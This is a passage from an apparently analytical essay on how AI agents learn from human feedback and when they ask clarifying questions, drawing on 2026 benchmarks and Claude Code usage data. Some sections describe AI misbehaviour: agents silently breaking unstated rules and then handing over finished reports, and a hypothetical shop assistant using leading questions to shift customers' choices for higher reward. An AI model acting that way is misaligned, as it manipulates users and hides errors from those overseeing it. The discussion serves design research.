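| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Very busy, to be disturbed only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

The busy user's 124 questions added about 0.13 points each. The attentive user answered 142 more questions for another 8.9 points, or about 0.06 points each. As Horvitz's equations imply, whether the extra questions were worthwhile depends on the value of the user's time. The agent adjusted to the description, so designers can influence this trade-off with a sentence of instruction.

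Finding the right moment to ask is harder than finding the right number of questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prevented agents from asking and instead supplied the missing information at fixed points. They set these points relative to the number of actions the same agent took with full instructions. The table shows the share of cases in which an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts when the missing information was the task's goal.

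| When the agent learned the goal | Tool-use tasks | Code repair |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting | 80% | 83% |
| After 10% of the actions | 78% | 86% |
| After 30% | 50% | 81% |
| After 50% | 44% | 67% |
| After 70% | 39% | 81% |
| After 90% | 39% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 46% |

In the tool-use tasks, which took only 6 to 20 actions, the answer lost most of its value almost immediately. An agent that picks the wrong approach in such a short task soon uses up most of its actions. In code repair, even a very late answer was much better than none. According to the paper's summary, any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than if it had never asked, but the code-repair results contradict this. Each column is also based on only about 20 combinations of task and model. On a third set of tasks, in a simulated company, agents failed so often even with full instructions that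 the timing of answers about missing goals made no visible difference.

Some gaps only become apparent during the work, so an agent can't ask everything at the start, as these results might suggest it should. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) withheld three to five necessary pieces of information from each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, a request might be to count "quick pit stops" in motor races without saying what counts as quick. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had only the task description. An agent therefore has to explore enough to see what is missing, then ask before it builds on a guess.

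The models Trinh and colleagues tested were bad at deciding what to ask. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 91% of the time with full information and 39% when it had to make that decision. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86% to 5%. These drops exaggerate the weakness, because an agent had to fill every gap to pass. An agent with a 61% chance of spotting each of four gaps finds all four in about 14% of attempts. Over three independent attempts, it has a 36% chance of finding all four at least once. Missing two gaps in five is therefore enough to account for a result like Claude's.

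Asking about everything is no solution either. Trinh and colleagues scored agents by combining recall, the share of gaps an agent asked about, with precision, the share of its questions that were relevant:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, which gives it a score of 14.5%. When the researchers trained a smaller model to raise this score, it asked better questions and completed more tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on. Another trained agent, described in *CLEAT* (2026), asked a question before answering 85.6% of deliberately vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in about 84% of all cases. Models can evidently learn when to ask.

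Missing rules are more worrying than missing goals. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 tasks, over 20,160 runs, with different kinds of information missing or ambiguous. With full instructions, agents completed 77% of the tasks and obeyed the rules in 98.7% of runs. When the instructions left out a rule, such as a ban on opening certain files, agents still completed 77.5% of the tasks but obeyed the missing rule in only 4.7% of runs. No run both completed the task and obeyed the missing rule.

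The test is harsh, since an agent can hardly obey a rule it hasn't been told, but people often leave rules unstated, such as the rule that a cleaner should not break the vases. The agents seldom asked about these rules. Huang and colleagues estimated that answering the questions agents did ask would have raised success by 24 points when goals were missing and only 3 when rules were missing. They didn't actually answer the questions, but instead replaced the result of each run that contained one with the same agent's average result under full instructions.

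If an agent quietly breaks a rule and then delivers a finished report, the user sees nothing that needs correcting. Such an agent therefore has more reason to ask beforehand than LookOut, which could act on a guess because an unwanted calendar window was obvious and easy to close. The lesson about asking still applies to more capable systems, but acting first and letting the user undo it, as LookOut did, works only for mistakes that people can see and reverse.

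Nearly all these figures come from simulated users, but Anthropic has data on real users of its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches in 35% and tried to clarify a vague request in 13%. Agents now share the work of deciding when a person steps in, but these counts don't measure how well they do it. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may still ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments.

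### Goals that move with the learner

Shah developed this lesson further than any of the others, since his argument for feedback depends on people's instrumental values changing. He left out how easily a learner can cause such changes without manipulating anyone, as the Wekinator did.

A designer who assumes that people's preferences change only through outside causes will misread feedback that the system itself has influenced. Suppose a manager has approved fifty plain-text reports from an assistant. The assistant then adds a chart to one, and the manager likes it and asks for charts from then on. A system that assumes one fixed preference will count fifty approvals for plain text and only a handful for charts. A system that gives recent feedback more weight will adapt faster, but it still has no record that its own chart changed the manager's mind. It could therefore mistake an effect of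 its behavior for evidence of what the manager had wanted all along.

The mistake becomes dangerous once the change increases the system's reward. For example, a shop's automated assistant might estimate that a customer is equally likely to want home delivery or collection, and earn a reward of 10 for satisfying a customer who wants delivery and 4 for one who wants collection. If it asks a neutral question, its average reward is 7. If it uses leading wording that makes 90% of customers choose delivery, the average rises to 9.4. Some alignment researchers would rule this out by requiring an unbiased learning process, in which nothing the system does can shift its own estimate in a predictable direction. Both the leading question and a helpful demonstration that predictably gives people a taste for charts would violate this requirement. Enforcing it strictly would therefore prevent much of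 what the musicians valued.

The researcher Alex Flint praised Michael Littman's 2021 talk on human-computer interaction but objected that it seemed to assume people have a fixed intention to communicate. In Flint's example, someone builds a wind monitor for paragliders. The first ones fall over in high winds, so the builder makes a stronger frame. The builder then learns that paragliders want to know how much the wind varies, and finally realizes that the project should be a hobby instead of a company. An AI system helping with the project could not have uncovered that final intention at the start, because the intention did not yet exist.

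Flint rejected the idea, close to Shah's description of instrumental values, that only the means had changed and some higher goal had stayed the same. Flint recalled years of engineering work in which even the highest-level aims had changed. A reader agreed that AI systems should know that intentions change, but questioned Flint's further suggestion that people and machines should both align with something "bigger" than either. Flint explained that "bigger" meant whatever causes people's intentions to develop as they do, which is hard to turn into a design. The more modest point, that a system should not extract someone's intentions once and treat them as final, supports Shah's case for continuing feedback.

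In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give a philosophical explanation of why intentions change. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values when they need them, so those preferences vary with time and context. They say that learning a reward function can work for a narrow task in which people are willing to trade off their values on a single scale, but that preferences cannot be the target for a general assistant. They list Shah's 2018 work among earlier criticisms of the approach they reject.

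Their alternative is to align an assistant with standards that the people it affects have agreed a good assistant should meet. This poses a harder problem for the 2018 proposal than the user studies alone did. If a person's wishes shift partly in response to the system, more feedback from them cannot establish which shifts were legitimate. An outside standard might establish this, but people would first have to agree on it.

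There is little direct evidence on how often goals change during a task. In Anthropic's data on interruptions of Claude Code, Claude classified about 5% as changes of requirements and 32% as people supplying missing context or corrections. The 5% probably underestimates how often people change their minds, since someone who wants something else after seeing the finished work can send another request instead of interrupting.

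The way people supervised the agent changed more clearly. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. People apparently moved from checking everything in advance to watching and stepping in. Silence can therefore mean different things from new and experienced users, and a learner that interprets feedback by a fixed rule will misread one group.

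This lesson applies unchanged to more capable systems. A system that gains from shifting people's goals would have an incentive to shift them further than the Wekinator did. The musicians' relaxed attitude would not suit such a system, though. The musicians could enjoy being surprised because they remained free to stop using the instrument.

### More than labels

Shah did want systems to learn from more than demonstrations, comparisons and rankings. He listed designers' reward functions, the state of the world and what people say as other sources, though he called natural language "notoriously hard to work with". He noted that these sources might contradict one another, and was particularly excited about having a system detect such a conflict, show it to the user and trust the user's answer. He did not expect this to work for superintelligent systems, because some contradictions would be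 too difficult for people to resolve.

Shah treated what people say as another source for inferring their preferences, but the people in Stumpf's study had wanted to tell the program how to reason. A designer who converts every remark into evidence about a reward loses much of what people said.

In his talk, Littman considered how someone could get a car to stop at red lights. They could penalize crashes and hope the car learns the connection, or demonstrate stopping and hope it infers the rule. They could also penalize it for running red lights, but it might learn to take detours around every traffic light. It is easier to tell the car to stop when the light is red. But Littman did not think rules were sufficient, and he described studies in which people without programming experience had trouble distinguishing a dog going outside while it is raining from rain starting while the dog is outside.

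Language models have removed much of the technical difficulty. Stumpf's algorithms could not have used most of the participants' suggestions without major changes, but a current agent can read any of them. Huang and colleagues found that agents nearly always obeyed clearly stated rules, obeyed ambiguous ones in 46.6% of runs, and rarely obeyed rules that were left out. Clicks of approval or disapproval, however many, would probably not convey a rule about a forbidden folder as efficiently as stating it.

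Vague wording can also hide missing information. Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail altogether could make them notice that something was missing. In runs by Huang and colleagues where nobody answered the agents' questions, agents succeeded 25% of the time with an ambiguous goal and only 12.5% with a missing one. Adding the estimated benefit of answers reverses the order, to 31.6% with an ambiguous goal and 36.6% with a missing one. The two studies are consistent if agents ask when a gap is obvious and carry on when a phrase is vague.

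How far this lesson applies to a very capable system depends on what people tell it. Advice about method becomes less useful as the system surpasses its user at the task, and even the weak text classifiers of earlier years did not reliably benefit from it. Rules and priorities remain useful because the user is still the authority on which folder is private or which mistake would be unacceptable.

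### Trying it on real people

The essays propose no trials with users. Shah suggested that overseers could learn to give the feedback their system expects, but did not ask whether they would succeed. His only direct evidence about real people's feedback was the observation from COACH. Someone who designed a system from the essays would choose an assumption about human feedback, perhaps train people to fit it, and have no way to find out if it was wrong.

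Researchers were still complaining about this gap eight years later. In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Shi (2026) argues that alignment research often treats the user interface as an "implementation detail", although the quality of feedback depends on it. Shi gives the example of InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, whose developers had people rank between four and nine answers at once instead of comparing two. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so each task produced far more data. But the comparisons from one ranking were closely related, so the developers had to change the training procedure to accommodate this interface choice.

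Shi divides a feedback interface into five stages. The system selects some of the AI's output, turns it into a visual form and displays it. The person then explores the display and gives feedback. Shi uses these stages to describe two interfaces in detail and to compare six in a table.

One of the two interfaces shows a simulated robot's behaviors in a circular chart, with similar behaviors close together. A person can compare whole groups, and preferring a group of five behaviors to a group of four implies up to 20 pairwise comparisons. The other, DxHF, breaks two long answers into claims, fades the less relevant ones and draws lines between matching claims. This could help a person who would otherwise skim both texts and choose the more fluent one.

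The paper contains no new experiment with users and reports no figures from the earlier studies of the two interfaces, both of which Shi co-wrote. It makes a reasonable case that interface design deserves attention, but does not measure how much better the feedback becomes. Six interfaces are also too few to establish what the field neglects. Shi does not mention that all six interfaces in the table, however rich their displays, reduce the person's judgment to comparisons or rankings, so people who want to explain their judgments still cannot.

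Shi cites a 2024 post on combining human and AI judgment, which Shah co-wrote, for the point that people's cognitive capacities are limited. Shah was evidently still interested in the human side of human-AI interaction.

The recent research on clarification has the same weakness as the essays. In the experiments by Trinh and colleagues, the "human" was a language model that supplied the missing fact if a question was relevant and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant. This simulated user answered at once, never got annoyed and never changed its mind. Some of the people who taught the robot Simon lost patience with its questions, and an agent trained with a simulated user like this would have no incentive to avoid annoying people in that way.

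Testing on people is not a guarantee either. Microsoft's Office Assistant did well in usability tests, but a few hours in a laboratory could not show how people would feel about the same offer of help every day for a year.

Asking users whether they are satisfied is even less informative when the system is more capable than they are. Researchers can instead plant known errors and count how many of them users catch with each version of an interface. Such a test might have revealed early on that the people judging OpenAI's simulated robot hand could not tell a real grasp from an apparent one.
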